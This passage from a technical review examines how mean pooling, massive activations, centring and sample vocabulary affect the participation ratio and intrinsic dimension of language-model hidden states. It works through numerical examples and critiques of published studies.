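The other 99 percent of the tokens still vary along 500 directions. With a value of 100 instead of 1,000, the PR would be about 35, and with a value of 10 it would be 501. The PR falls quickly as the value grows because variance depends on the square of the value, and the denominator of the PR squares the variance.

Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, proved a bound for the matrix of a single text's hidden states. Let M be the squared length of the first token's vector, R the sum of the squared lengths of the other vectors, and α a measure (from 0 to 1) of how closely those vectors line up with the first. The square of the largest singular value is then at least M + αR, because M + αR is the sum of the vectors' squared projections onto the first token's direction, and the square of the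 largest singular value is the largest such sum for any direction.

Suppose a text has 1,000 tokens and the first token's vector is 100 times as long as each of the others. Its squared length, M, is then about ten times R, the sum of the other squared lengths. Even if the other vectors have no component along the first (α = 0), the leading direction accounts for at least 90.9 percent of the total squared length, so the participation ratio (PR) of the uncentred matrix cannot exceed 1.21.

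Researchers had already noticed that the entropy of the singular-value shares drops in the middle layers, and had called the drop a compression valley. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues then compared six models, from 410 million to about eight billion parameters, on 7,500 school mathematics problems, and found that the valley begins at the layer where the first token's activation becomes enormous. Changes in the entropy and in the size of that activation had an average correlation of −0.9 across models, although Llama 3 8B was an extreme outlier.

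An intervention on Llama 3 8B tested whether the large token causes the valley or is only correlated with it. The intervention removed what the first layer's feed-forward network adds to the first token. The token then stayed at most twice the size of the others, the attention sinks disappeared, and the entropy remained at 0.4 to 0.5 instead of falling to 0.02. Some other models develop massive activations in several stages, and only removing every stage eliminated the valley completely.

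This is strong evidence about the cause of the valley, but it also limits what we can infer from the valley, because one row can make a matrix almost one-dimensional while the other rows remain as varied as before. Removing a massive activation also changes what the later layers compute, so the intervention does not directly measure how varied the other tokens were in the intact model. Dropping the first token's row from the matrix, without changing the model, would measure that.

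Chun and colleagues found that the PR rises towards the middle layers of Llama 3, whereas Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found compression there in Llama 3 8B. These results need not conflict, because Chun and colleagues measured only the final token of each of many sentences, while Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues measured all the tokens of one text, including the first, whose activation is enormous. Neither result is enough to conclude that the middle layers compress in general.

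### Centring and normalization

Centring removes any offset that all the vectors share. If every token in the example above had the value 1,000 in the extra direction, that direction would have no variance, and the PR would be 500. Without centring, the PR would be 1.001, because the formula would count the shared offset as variance. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues define their entropy using the singular values of the uncentred token matrix, so a low value can reflect a shared offset as well as an outlier.

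Centring does not help when only one token in 100 has the large value. The mean in the extra direction is then 10, and subtracting it leaves the affected tokens at 990. Other treatments make a much larger difference:

| Treatment of the example data | PR |
|---|---|
| No centring | 1.10 |
| Centring | 1.10 |
| Centring, after scaling every vector to length 1 | 486 |
| Centring, after scaling every coordinate to variance 1 | 501 |
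| Centring, after dropping the affected tokens | 500 |

The last three results are close together only because the example is so simple. Scaling each vector to length 1 discards differences in length, but it resembles what happens inside the model. In models such as Qwen3-4B, attention and the feed-forward network both take as input a hidden state that RMSNorm has already rescaled, so they never receive the first token at its full size. PRs computed before and after RMSNorm describe different vectors, even within the same layer.

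Scaling each coordinate to variance 1 is more drastic because it makes the lowest-variance coordinate count as much as the highest-variance one. If the low-variance coordinates contain mostly noise, the PR rises for the reason given earlier. Dropping the tokens with massive activations changes the other vectors least, but the researcher has to find every such token. Removing the first token is not enough if delimiters also have massive activations. Researchers who pool first still face this choice, because a text's average contains a diluted share of any extreme value.

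The PR can also differ considerably depending on which mean a researcher subtracts. Subtracting the mean of the whole set keeps the differences between texts, while subtracting each text's own mean removes them and leaves only the variation of tokens within texts. "Centred" can describe either procedure.

### Which words are in the sample

Even a large, clean and properly centred sample may not answer the researcher's question. For example, *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations* (Osman, Baroni and Macocco, 2026) compares nouns with prepositions in Qwen3-8B, using the hidden state of the final token in 10,000 passages for each class. It estimates intrinsic dimension with GRIDE, from the distances to each point's 64th and 128th nearest neighbours.

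Nouns had a higher intrinsic dimension than prepositions at nearly every layer in a sample with more than 2,600 different nouns but only about 43 different prepositions. When Osman and colleagues used 25 words from each class, with 400 passages per word, prepositions had the higher intrinsic dimension. The first result is therefore weak evidence that nouns have a richer geometry because their meanings are more varied.

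One experiment used eleven sets of 10,000 passages, with the number of different final nouns ranging from one to 10,000 across the sets. The hidden states of the same noun in different passages tend to form a cluster. If a cluster has more than k members, a point's k nearest neighbours can all come from the same noun, and the dimensionality estimate then describes how context changes that noun's hidden state. If the cluster is much smaller than k, most of the neighbours come from other nouns, and the estimate describes how the hidden states of different nouns differ from each other.

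With N passages divided equally among n nouns, each noun has N/n passages. The change from one kind of estimate to the other should begin when N/n equals k, that is, at

n = N/k.

For 10,000 passages and k = 128, this is about 78 nouns. The formula has no fitted parameters, and it predicted the change at all six neighbourhood sizes tested, from 16 to 512. It also held in seven other models, with a different neighbour-based estimator, and for a mixture of parts of speech.

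The formula explains the original comparison. The prepositions averaged more than 200 passages per word, well above 128, so most of their neighbours could be the same word. The nouns had about four passages each, so nearly all of their neighbours had to be different words. The dimensionality for prepositions therefore mostly described the effect of context, while the dimensionality for nouns described the differences among nouns. In the matched comparison, both classes had 400 passages per word, so both numbers described the effect of context.

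Having more words raises the intrinsic dimension, up to a plateau, when neighbours are mostly different words, but lowers it when neighbours are mostly the same word, perhaps because each cluster then has fewer members and covers fewer directions. Adding vocabulary to both sides of a comparison would therefore not be enough to make it fair.

The shape of the curve across layers was more robust. A peak appeared in the middle layers with both few words and many, so it is unlikely to be a product of the vocabulary. A second, sharper peak appeared in late layers only when n was close to N/k. There, the clusters loosen across the layers, and for the most varied sets the share of same-word neighbours falls from nearly 1 to between 0.2 and 0.4. Osman and colleagues regard the second peak as an artefact of the estimate changing from one kind to the other.

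The vocabulary limits the PR, though not through the formula n = N/k, because the PR has no neighbourhood size. The average vectors of 43 prepositions span at most 42 directions after centring. Any other directions must come from how context changes each word's vector. If differences between words account for 95 percent of the variance, 10,000 passages that each end in one of 43 prepositions cannot have a PR above 47 (42 divided by 0.95²), and collecting more passages with the same words would not change that. The limit rises as context accounts for more of the variance.

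The correction for small samples does not remove this limit, because it estimates the PR of the population that the samples came from. If that population contains only 43 words, the corrected PR describes only those 43 words. Chun and colleagues also allow samples to be weighted, so researchers can count inputs less when they know those inputs are too common, but weighting cannot add words or topics that the sample lacks.

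## Why does averaging over tokens lower the participation ratio?

Mean pooling averages the activations over each text, so each row of the data matrix represents a whole text instead of a single token. Averaging cancels most of the variation within texts and keeps the differences between them. If texts differ along only a few directions, the participation ratio (PR) falls.

### Variance between texts and within them

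Write the hidden state of token t in text i as

x_it = m + a_i + e_it.

Here m is the overall mean, a_i is the text effect (the offset of text i's own underlying mean from m), and e_it is the token's deviation from its text's mean. The covariance of the text effects is the between-text covariance, Σ_B. The covariance of the deviations is the within-text covariance, Σ_W. If the deviations are unrelated to the text effects, the two covariances add:

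C_token = Σ_B + Σ_W.

Now average the n tokens of each text. All n tokens share the same text effect, so it passes through the average unchanged. If the deviations are also independent of one another, averaging divides their covariance by n:

C_pooled = Σ_B + Σ_W/n.

The PR is (tr C)²/tr(C²). Let b and w be the traces of Σ_B and Σ_W, B₂ and W₂ the traces of their squares, and c the trace of the product Σ_B Σ_W. The PR for averages of n tokens is then

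PR_n = (b + w/n)² / (B₂ + 2c/n + W₂/n²).

Setting n = 1 gives the PR of the tokens. As n grows, the terms with w, c and W₂ vanish and the formula approaches b²/B₂, which is the PR of the underlying text means.

The same arithmetic reduces noise when researchers average a word's hidden states over contexts, as in *Through the Looking Glass*, or a neuron's responses over repeated trials, an option Chun and colleagues consider. Mean pooling in effect treats the differences between a text's tokens as noise.

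### From 378 directions to six

Take hidden states with 1,000 coordinates. Within each text, tokens vary with variance 1 in every coordinate. Between texts, the means vary with variance 20 in five of the coordinates and not at all in the others. Then b = 100, w = 1,000, B₂ = 2,000, W₂ = 1,000 and c = 100. The formula gives:

| Tokens averaged per text | Total variance | Share from differences between texts | PR |
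|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,100 | 9% | 378 |
| 10 | 200 | 50% | 19.7 |
| 100 | 110 | 91% | 6.0 |
| 1,000 | 101 | 99% | 5.1 |
| No limit | 100 | 100% | 5 |

At n = 10, within-text variance still makes up half the total, but the PR has fallen by 95 percent. This happens because the PR's denominator squares each eigenvalue, which gives large eigenvalues more weight. The five text directions have eigenvalues of 20.1 and together contribute 2,020 to the sum of squares, while the other 995 directions have eigenvalues of 0.1 and together contribute only 10.

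When the within-text variance is spread this thinly, a simpler expression is nearly exact:

PR_n ≈ (b²/B₂) × (1 + w/(nb))².

How quickly the PR falls therefore depends on w/b, the ratio of within-text to between-text variance. In the example the ratio is 10, and averaging about 200 tokens brings the PR within roughly 10 percent of its limit. A model whose tokens already sit close to their text's mean has a smaller ratio, so averaging removes less within-text variance. Hara and colleagues found that tokens concentrate in this way in text encoders fine-tuned to place related texts near each other.

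### The same averaging with shuffled tokens

It would be natural to conclude from the table that averaging destroys dimensions. To see why that is wrong, put the tokens of all the texts into one bag and average random handfuls of 100. Each token in a handful now has its own text effect as well as its own deviation, and both kinds of variation shrink at the same rate:

C_shuffled = (Σ_B + Σ_W)/n.

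This is the token covariance divided by a constant, and rescaling all the data doesn't change the PR.

| Rows of the data matrix | Total variance | PR |
|---|---|---|
| Single tokens | 1,100 | 378 |
| Averages of 100 tokens from the same text | 110 | 6.0 |
| Averages of 100 tokens from random texts | 11 | 378 |

The shuffled averages have a tenth of the variance of the ordinary text averages and more than sixty times their PR. So the drop in PR comes from grouping the tokens by text, not from averaging alone. When the tokens in each average come from the same text, the text effects remain while everything else cancels.

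Before pooling, the five directions are already in the token data, where each has variance 21, compared with 1 in every other direction. The token PR is high because the 995 weaker directions together hold 90 percent of the variance. Pooling removes the within-text variance and leaves the variance between text means, which was low-dimensional from the start.

The PR of 378 for shuffled averages is the population value, and a finite sample would give a lower one. By the scaling law in the previous section, 1,000 shuffled averages would have a measured PR of about 274, because 1,000 rows is a small sample for data spread over this many dimensions. Small sample size can cause some of the drop in PR that researchers see when they go from many token rows to few text rows.

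### What has to fall and what can rise

Under this model, pooling cannot raise the total variance or the variance along any direction, because b + w/n is never larger than b + w. If all texts have the same length, this holds even when tokens are not independent, because the token covariance equals the covariance of the text averages plus the average covariance of tokens around their text's average. The guarantee is weaker when lengths differ, because longer texts have more rows in the token matrix, while every text has one row in the pooled matrix. A few short, unusual texts can therefore add more variance after pooling than before.

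Averaging does not always lower the PR. The PR falls in the example because the text means occupy few directions and the deviations occupy many. It rises when the means occupy many directions and the deviations few. Suppose the text means have variance 1 in each of 100 directions, and the tokens of a text differ only along one further direction, with variance 1,000. The token PR is 1.2, because that one direction holds most of the variance. Averaging 100 tokens reduces its variance to 10, and the PR rises to 60.5. If Σ_W is a multiple of Σ_B, pooling does not change the PR.

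The PR can also rise and then fall as texts get longer. Suppose texts differ from each other along one direction with variance 1, and tokens within a text vary along another with variance 100. The PR is then 1.02 for single tokens, 2 for averages of 100 tokens, when the two variances match, and 1.02 again for averages of 10,000. Measuring the PR at only two text lengths is therefore a poor guide to its value at other lengths.

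### Correlated tokens and the effective number of tokens

The division by n assumed that the tokens of a text deviate from its mean independently, but in real text the deviations of neighbouring tokens are correlated. For example, when a paragraph about a court case turns to the judge's childhood, it will stay on that subject for several sentences. The hidden states in those sentences share a deviation from the text's mean, and averaging them cannot cancel it.

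The correction has to be made separately for each direction. Let ρ(τ) be the correlation, along one direction, between the deviations of two tokens τ positions apart in the same text. The effective number of tokens for that direction is

n_eff = n / (1 + 2 Σ (1 − τ/n) ρ(τ)),

where the sum runs over τ from 1 to n − 1. The pooled vector's within-text variance along the direction is the original variance divided by n_eff instead of n.

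Suppose the correlation shrinks by a constant factor r with each further position. For a text of 200 tokens, n_eff is 200 when r = 0, 67 when r = 0.5, 11 when r = 0.9 and 1.8 when r = 0.99. Averaging over the 200 tokens therefore keeps more than half of the within-text variance in a direction with r = 0.99, compared with 0.5% in a direction with independent deviations (r = 0).

Slow variation along directions without text effects raises the PR of the pooled vectors above the simple formula's prediction. In the worked example, averages of 200 independent tokens have a PR of 5.5, but the PR is 8.8 if 50 of these directions vary slowly, with r = 0.99. The extra directions are real variation in the pooled vectors, but they come from slow deviations that did not average out within a text, not from its long-run mean. In a text of 200 tokens, no measurement can separate a very slow deviation from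 a text effect, so the division between Σ_B and Σ_W depends partly on text length.

In *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026) measured such correlations in five language models with 160 million to about nine billion parameters. They subtracted the mean from the hidden states, scaled them to an average squared length of 1, and computed the average dot product between the states of two tokens in the same text for each distance between them. The sum of these averages over all distances grew roughly steadily with depth in every model.

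At large distances, the dot product settles on a plateau above zero, which Cagnetta and Acevedo attribute to the mean representation of each sequence. Two distant tokens share only their text effect, so in the notation used here the plateau is approximately b/(b + w), the between-text share of the variance. The plateau is higher in deeper layers, so pooling should remove a smaller share of the variance there. The PR also depends on how many directions each part of the variance occupies.

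When Cagnetta and Acevedo shuffled the token positions within each text, only the plateau remained. (Unlike the shuffle above, this one leaves the mean-pooled vector unchanged, because reordering a text's tokens cannot change their average.) When they instead subtracted each text's mean, the summed correlation roughly levelled off in the second half of the network, where before it had kept growing. This remaining correlation is what reduces the effective number of tokens. However, their measure adds up all directions, so it gives one average, while computing the PR of pooled vectors requires a value for each direction.

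The formula for n_eff also assumes that correlations between tokens depend only on the distance between them, not on their position in the text. *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025) reports that in two language models the correlations changed with position, and the intrinsic dimension of the hidden states at a given position rose steadily through the text. A weighted sum of the 500 preceding hidden states could also account for up to 80 percent of the variance of the next one. Some of this is expected by chance, since 500 unrelated vectors in a space of 2,304 coordinates would capture about 22 percent of a random vector's variance, but the rest is strong evidence against treating tokens as independent.

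A text's later tokens are therefore not just more draws from the same distribution as its earlier ones. The covariance of the average can still be written as Σ_B plus the average of the deviations' covariances over all pairs of positions. But applying the formula for PR_n to a PR measured on averages of 50 tokens may not correctly predict the PR for averages of 500.

### Topic survives averaging better than word identity

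Because n_eff differs between directions, averaging preserves slow variation across tokens and suppresses fast variation. Several groups have used sparse autoencoders to study whether the slow directions have anything in common.

Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, trained autoencoders in which a fifth of the features had to respond similarly to neighbouring tokens and the rest were unconstrained. They then applied the autoencoders to exam questions from many subjects. The constrained features grouped tokens by subject and by question, and the unconstrained ones grouped them more by part of speech. Probes on the full set of features identified subjects and questions more accurately than probes on two ordinary kinds of sparse autoencoder. The constrained features vary slowly because the training required it, but the training used no labels for subject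 or grammar, so it is informative that these features captured the subject.

*Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives each feature its own timescale and reports a similar division. Automated descriptions suggest that the slow features represent broad topics, and the slowest features recover most of the information about a question's subject. The fast features are more active at nouns, which have clear content of their own, while the slow ones are more active at punctuation and conjunctions. A mean-pooled vector may therefore get some of its topic information from tokens that mean little by themselves.

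These studies show an association between speed and kind of content. Cagnetta and Acevedo provide evidence that slow features also produce the correlation between tokens. They took stretches of text in which one feature stayed active and removed its direction from every token but the last. This reduced the average dot product with the last token by 3 to 13 percent, depending on the model and the texts, and one could hardly expect a larger effect from removing one feature among thousands. Removing a feature that was active at the start of the stretch but didn't persist reduced the dot product by at most 0.7 percent.

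The filter is also visible in the pooled vector. In *Mechanistic Decomposition of Sentence Representations* (2025), a few dictionary directions dominate the average of a sentence's tokens, while a direction that responds to numerals has little influence on it. But a direction that contributes a lot to the average doesn't necessarily contribute much to the PR. If it is equally active in every text, it adds only to the overall mean m, which centring removes.

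### Shrinking distances and falling dimensionality

The shared mean matters a great deal for a different effect of pooling. In *Pooling and Semantic Shift*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2026) use two theorems and experiments to argue that pooling inevitably makes text vectors collapse towards one another.

The first theorem concerns a single text. Take the vectors of its k sentences, each of length 1, and average them. Let C_pair be the mean cosine distance between two different sentences (one minus the cosine similarity), and C_mean the mean cosine distance between a sentence and the average. Then

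C_mean = 1 − √(1 − C_pair (k − 1)/k).

C_mean equals one minus the length of the average vector, which is shorter when the sentence vectors differ more. For ten sentences, the average is 0.09 from a typical sentence when C_pair is 0.2, and 0.26 when C_pair is 0.5. So a pooled vector represents each part of a varied text less well than each part of a uniform one.

The theorem is about literal averages, but an embedding model, which turns a text into one vector, reads the whole text at once. To test whether the pattern also holds for these models, Gao, Xu and colleagues encoded groups of ten sentences both separately and joined into one text. The relationship held well, with a rank correlation between C_pair and C_mean of 0.82 to 0.99 across five models and five collections of text. But this test compares a text with its own sentences, so it doesn't measure how many directions a set of texts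 occupies.

The second theorem is about a whole set of n vectors of length 1. It replaces each vector with the average of itself and k others drawn at random from the set, and proves that the mean pairwise distance must fall. Distance here means one minus the dot product. By the paper's own formula, the fall is

(1 − α²)(1 − S_V)/n,

where S_V is the mean dot product between two different vectors of the original set, and α is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks as k grows. The fall can therefore never exceed (1 − S_V)/n. Because the original distance is 1 − S_V, that is at most one part in n: 1 percent for a hundred vectors and 0.02 percent for five thousand. The theorem is correct, but the collapse that it guarantees is negligible for any large set.

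When k reaches n − 1, every vector is replaced by the same global average, but the mean "distance" falls by only one part in n, so the measure largely misses a total collapse. The "distance" is one minus the dot product, so a short vector has a nonzero "distance" from itself. Averaging barely changes the mean dot product, which in a large set is close to the squared length of the global mean both before and after.

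What does change is the length of the vectors. Let s be the mean dot product S_V and let each new vector average m random members of a large set. Two new vectors still have a mean dot product of about s, but their mean squared length falls from 1 to s + (1 − s)/m. Dividing one by the other gives an approximate cosine similarity, and a cosine distance of about

(1 − s) / (1 − s + ms).

How averaging changes the cosine distance depends on s. If the vectors have no common component, s is zero and the cosine distance stays at 1 however many vectors go into each average. The averages get shorter but point in as many directions as before. If there is a common component, averaging shrinks the deviations around it until it makes up most of each average, so the averages all point in roughly the same direction.

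Gao, Xu and colleagues report the mean cosine distance between single sentences from scientific abstracts for several embedding models. The last column applies the formula above to those values:

| Embedding model | Mean distance between single sentences | Predicted distance between random averages of ten |
|---|---|---|
| all-mpnet | 0.865 | 0.39 |
| bge-large | 0.505 | 0.09 |
| e5-large | 0.231 | 0.03 |
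| No shared mean (hypothetical) | 1 | 1 |

The paper mentions that shorter vectors make the collapse worse for cosine distance. The arithmetic suggests that in a large set this shortening accounts for nearly all of the collapse, and that it has this effect only if the vectors share a nonzero mean. The paper illustrates the collapse with a simulation of 100 vectors spread evenly over a sphere, and says their averages gather in an ever narrower cone. This is doubtful because the mean of such vectors is close to zero, so the cosine distance between averages of nine vectors should fall only from about 1 to about 0.9.

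The experiments are better evidence than the theorem. They separate length from content by building longer units in three ways: repeating one sentence up to ten times, joining consecutive sentences, or joining sentences chosen at random. For bge-large on scientific abstracts, repetition reduced the mean cosine distance slowly. Consecutive sentences reduced it faster, and random ones reduced it about three times as much as repetition. The order was the same for two other models. Mixed content is therefore a much stronger cause of concentration than length. Length still has some effect, because repetition reduced the distance even though averaging identical vectors would change nothing. Earlier work attributes this effect to attention, which smooths out differences between tokens more strongly in longer inputs.

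Gao, Xu and colleagues also tested whether the concentration harms search. They looked up single sentences among the longer units and checked whether the nearest unit was the one built from that sentence. With repeated sentences, it almost always was. With units of ten mixed sentences, bge-large found the correct unit 42 percent of the time when the sentences were consecutive and 57 percent when they were random. These figures probably overstate the harm. Each sentence occurs in about ten of the mixed units, but only the unit that begins with it counts as correct, so some of the misses are units that contain the sentence.

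This concentration does not imply a lower PR. The second theorem concerns averages of vectors drawn at random from the whole set, as in the shuffled case. The cloud shrinks and its cosine distances can become tiny, but its PR stays the same. Shrinkage can lower the PR only if the PR is computed without subtracting the mean. For example, if the tokens of the worked example share a mean of length 10 in a direction of its own, the uncentred PR is 109 for single tokens, 4.4 for shuffled averages of ten and 1.2 for shuffled averages of a hundred. The centred PR is 378 in all three cases.

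## How far does the number fall in trained models, and when does it not fall?

No published study appears to report the participation ratio (PR) or effective rank of the same language model's hidden states before and after mean pooling. The drop from 378 to 6.0 in the previous section was calculated from made-up variances, so it is unclear how typical a drop of that size is.

There are separate measurements of tokens and of pooled texts. In *Through the Looking Glass*, the PR was about 100 in layers with 768 coordinates, for tokens averaged over contexts. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* reports that attention outputs, which are added to the hidden states, have an effective dimensionality of about 60 percent of the full space. The lowest pooled figure below is a PR of less than 10. But these figures come from different models, texts and measures, so the gap between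 them does not measure the effect of pooling.

### Averaging over positions in an image model

The nearest thing to a before-and-after comparison comes from an image classifier. *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models* (Valeriani, Doimo et al., 2023) used TwoNN to estimate the intrinsic dimension of CIFAR10 image representations in Wide-ResNet28-8, a convolutional network. Each layer turns an image into a grid of vectors, one per position, with one coordinate per channel. The paper estimated the dimension from the whole grid and again after averaging over all positions. Averaging lowered the estimates, most of all in the early layers, but the curve across layers kept its bell shape. The paper plots this shift but gives no figures for its size.

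Valeriani and colleagues attribute the large shift in the early layers to the small number of channels there. The network has 16 channels near its input and 128, 256 and 512 in later layers. Averaging over positions leaves one number per channel, and vectors with 16 coordinates cannot have an intrinsic dimension above 16. If a 16-channel layer keeps the full 32 × 32 resolution of a CIFAR10 image, averaging reduces 16,384 numbers to 16.

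Unlike in the comparison between tokens and texts, each image here is a single row both before and after averaging. Before averaging, the row holds the vectors of all positions end to end. This choice greatly affects the starting PR. In the previous section's worked example, the PR before averaging would be about 600 instead of 378 if each row held a text's 100 token vectors end to end.

The direction of the shift is also unsurprising. Averaging is a linear map from the long row to the short one, and a linear map cannot raise the true intrinsic dimension of a set, although it can raise an estimate of it. A linear map can also raise the PR by removing a dominant direction and leaving a more even spectrum.

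The paper's main results all use averaged vectors, and Valeriani and colleagues cite the image experiment as a reason to trust the shape of their curves. They argue that the ceiling that flattened the early ResNet layers doesn't apply to large transformers, which have hundreds or thousands of coordinates in every layer, far more than the intrinsic dimensions they measured. This is a fair argument about the ceiling, but it doesn't address how averaging also cancels variation within each input, which happens at any width. They could not check this directly on their image transformers, because an unpooled image takes up to 524,288 numbers and they had 90,000 images.

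Their results for proteins do show that averaging doesn't always leave a handful of dimensions. They averaged the hidden states of ESM-2, a family of protein language models, over the amino acids of each of 25,299 proteins:

| Model | Coordinates | Highest intrinsic dimension | Intrinsic dimension in the middle layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESM-2, 35 million parameters | 480 | about 20 | 5 to 7 |
| ESM-2, 650 million parameters | 1,280 | about 25 | 5 to 7 |
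| ESM-2, 3 billion parameters | 2,560 | about 32 | 5 to 7 |

The peak comes in the first third of the network. Since the pooling rule and the proteins are the same at every layer, pooling alone cannot explain why the estimate is 32 at one layer and 6 at another. It could still contribute, because layers differ in how much of their variance lies within a protein. When that share is large, more within-protein variation remains after averaging, and TwoNN is sensitive to even small amounts of it.

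An earlier study estimated the intrinsic dimension of protein sequences from distances between aligned sequences, without a neural network or pooling, and obtained 6 to 12. This roughly agrees with the 5 to 7 in the middle layers, so the low value there probably reflects how proteins vary and isn't just a result of mean pooling.

### How few directions pooled texts occupy

The most useful figures for text come from *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (Liu and Shu, 2026), a study of about 915,000 Reddit comments. Liu and Shu encoded the comments with three models and scaled every text vector to length 1. They mean-pooled the last layer of DeBERTa-v3-base, a general-purpose encoder not trained for sentence similarity. The other two models, BGE-base and all-mpnet-base, were trained to place similar sentences near each other.

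| Encoder | Average cosine similarity of two random comments | Share of the leading direction, mean not subtracted | Share of the first principal direction, mean subtracted | Share of the first ten, mean subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-v3-base | 0.924 | 92.5% | 32% | 66% |
| BGE-base | 0.520 | 52.5% | 3–4% | 21–23% |
| all-mpnet-base | 0.111 | 12.6% | 3–4% | 21–23% |

Liu and Shu do not report a PR, but the shares limit it. The PR is the reciprocal of the sum of squared shares. For DeBERTa with the mean subtracted, the first direction contributes 0.32² ≈ 0.102 to that sum, and the next nine, which together hold 34 percent, contribute at least 0.013. The PR is therefore at most about 9, and the most uneven spectrum that fits the same shares gives about 5. Without subtracting the mean, the PR would be below 1.2.

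For the other two encoders, no direction accounts for more than about 4 percent of the variance, so the PR must be above 20. Pooled vectors are therefore not always low-dimensional, and their dimensionality on the same comments depends heavily on the encoder. A researcher with only the DeBERTa vectors might conclude that Reddit comments differ in about seven ways.

Liu and Shu did not measure the PR of DeBERTa's tokens, so we cannot say how far the number fell. DeBERTa's token PR might be in the hundreds, or a few extreme coordinates might already have made it small.

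### Low variance is a different finding

In *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Summarization*, Arda and Yener (2025) encoded 11,490 news articles with BGE-M3, an embedding model with 1,024 coordinates. They report that mean pooling gave vectors with "very low variance", so they switched to the vector of the special classification token, but they give no figures comparing the two.

Low variance does not imply a low PR. The shuffled averages in the previous section had a hundredth of the tokens' variance but exactly the same PR.

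Arda and Yener wanted to compute the length of the shortest summary that keeps the error below a chosen level, and that length does depend on variance. In their formula, a direction with variance λ adds ½ log(λ/c) to the length if λ is above a threshold c, and nothing otherwise. The threshold depends on the permitted error. If pooling shrinks all the variances while the permitted error stays the same, fewer of them exceed the threshold, even if the shape of the spectrum doesn't change.

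They suggest that the variance is low because many tokens recur in every text, which makes the averages alike. They did not test this, but it is plausible because common words contribute much the same amount to every average. The articles are 965 tokens long on average, so averaging would also reduce within-text variance to about a thousandth if the tokens' deviations were independent. Leaving the common words out of the average and checking whether the variance rises could help separate the two explanations.

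### How much of the variance lies between texts

The size of the fall depends largely on the ratio of within-text to between-text variance, so measuring that ratio would be a good substitute for a direct comparison. In *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden*, Abrahao (2026) measured something similar at one late layer of each of 14 models, using Wikipedia articles from WikiText-103. The models came from the GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5 families and had 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

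The method sorts hidden states by the token that comes next. All states that precede "the" form one class, all states that precede "court" form another, and a clustering algorithm groups the classes into ten broader categories. The total variance then splits exactly into three parts:

| Part of the variance | Share in 13 models | Share in GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|
| Between states with the same next token | 79–91% | 69% |
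| Between next tokens in the same category | 4–13% | 4% |
| Between categories | 4–12% | 28% |

Abrahao treats GPT-2 XL as a degenerate case because its class averages lie almost on one line. In the other models, the shares showed no consistent trend with size. They barely changed in the models where Abrahao raised the number of next tokens from about 500 to about 25,000.

The 79 to 91 percent does not measure how much variance pooling removes, because Abrahao's method does not divide the variance by text. If two hidden states both precede "the", one in a recipe and one in a court ruling, the method puts the difference between them in the first row of the table. A division by text would put much of that difference in the between-text variance, which pooling keeps. If two states come from the same ruling, one before "the" and one before "court", their difference falls in the second or third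 row, but pooling mostly removes it because it lies within a text. Differences between texts could make up most of the first row or hardly any of it.

The other two rows are more informative about pooling. In them, 9 to 21 percent of the variance (31 percent in GPT-2 XL) depends on which token comes next. Most of this variance should cancel in an average, because the next token changes at almost every position and long texts use common tokens in broadly similar proportions. These percentages are therefore a rough minimum for what pooling removes from these layers. Repeating the calculation with texts as the classes would give the ratio itself. The long-distance correlations that Cagnetta and Acevedo measured come closer to that ratio.

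In the LessWrong post *Each Llama3-8b text uses a different "random" subspace of the activation space*, tailcalled (2024) tested how many directions Llama 3 8B needs to predict a single short text. They stacked the text's vectors from all layers into one matrix, found its strongest directions, and then let each layer write only along the top n. The model predicted the text as well as before once n reached 1,886 of the 4,096 directions. The overlap between the subspaces of four texts was within about 1 percent of what random subspaces would have, and tailcalled described this as "kind of a null result".

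The count of 1,886 is much less striking given the text's length. The text has roughly 70 tokens, so 32 layers give about 2,250 vectors, which span at most about 2,250 directions. Keeping all of those directions would reproduce the original computation, or very nearly, so the count had to be below that number. A longer text might well have given a larger count.

The overlap test is also weak evidence that texts have nothing in common, because it counts the weakest of the 1,886 directions as much as the strongest. Two random subspaces of that size would overlap by about 868 dimensions. If the two texts shared their 25 strongest directions and were otherwise random, the overlap would be about 876, a difference of less than 1 percent. Those 25 directions could hold most of the variance and largely determine the PR. The experiment is therefore not evidence for or against a low PR for text averages.

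### When pooling raises the participation ratio

Massive activations can reverse the usual effect. In the earlier example, tokens had variance 1 in each of 500 directions, and the PR fell to 1.10 because one token in 100 had the value 1,000 in a further direction. Suppose that this token is the first of each text, and that 50 of the 500 directions vary only between texts and the other 450 only within them.

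If every text has exactly 100 tokens, the extreme value adds 1,000/100 = 10 to every average. A constant has no variance, so the extra direction disappears from the covariance matrix. The 50 text directions keep variance 1 and the other 450 shrink to 0.01. The PR is

(50 + 4.5)² / (50 + 0.045) ≈ 59.

Pooling raises the PR from 1.1 to 59 when the data include the first token of each text. Those tokens are only 1 percent of the total, but if one drops them before measuring anything, the token PR is 500 and pooling lowers it to about 59.

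Real texts have different lengths, and then the extreme value is no longer constant after pooling. In a text of n tokens it adds 1,000/n to the average, which is 20 for a text of 50 tokens and 5 for a text of 200. In the table, half the texts have one length and half have the other:

| Text lengths in tokens | Value after pooling in the extra direction | Variance in that direction | PR of the pooled vectors |
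|---|---|---|---|
| 100 and 100 | 10 and 10 | 0 | 59 |
| 90 and 110 | 11.1 and 9.1 | 1.0 | 60 |
| 80 and 125 | 12.5 and 8 | 5.1 | 47 |
| 50 and 200 | 20 and 5 | 56 | 3.9 |
| 20 and 500 | 50 and 2 | 576 | 1.2 |

When the texts have lengths of 20 and 500, the pooled vectors look one-dimensional, and that dimension is text length. The 50 directions in which the texts really differ keep the same variance as before. Small differences in length have little effect, but lengths in collections of comments, articles or answers often differ by a factor of ten or more. Dropping the first token restores the PR to about 62 for lengths of 50 and 200.

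These are again worked examples. Nobody seems to have reported that mean pooling raises PR in a trained model, though it would be easy to check in layers where the first token's activation is enormous, such as the middle layers of Llama 3 8B.

### Evidence for the effect of text length

Text length can produce a principal direction only if the average pooled vector shifts as texts get longer. Several studies show that pooled vectors depend on length, but most of them don't measure this shift.

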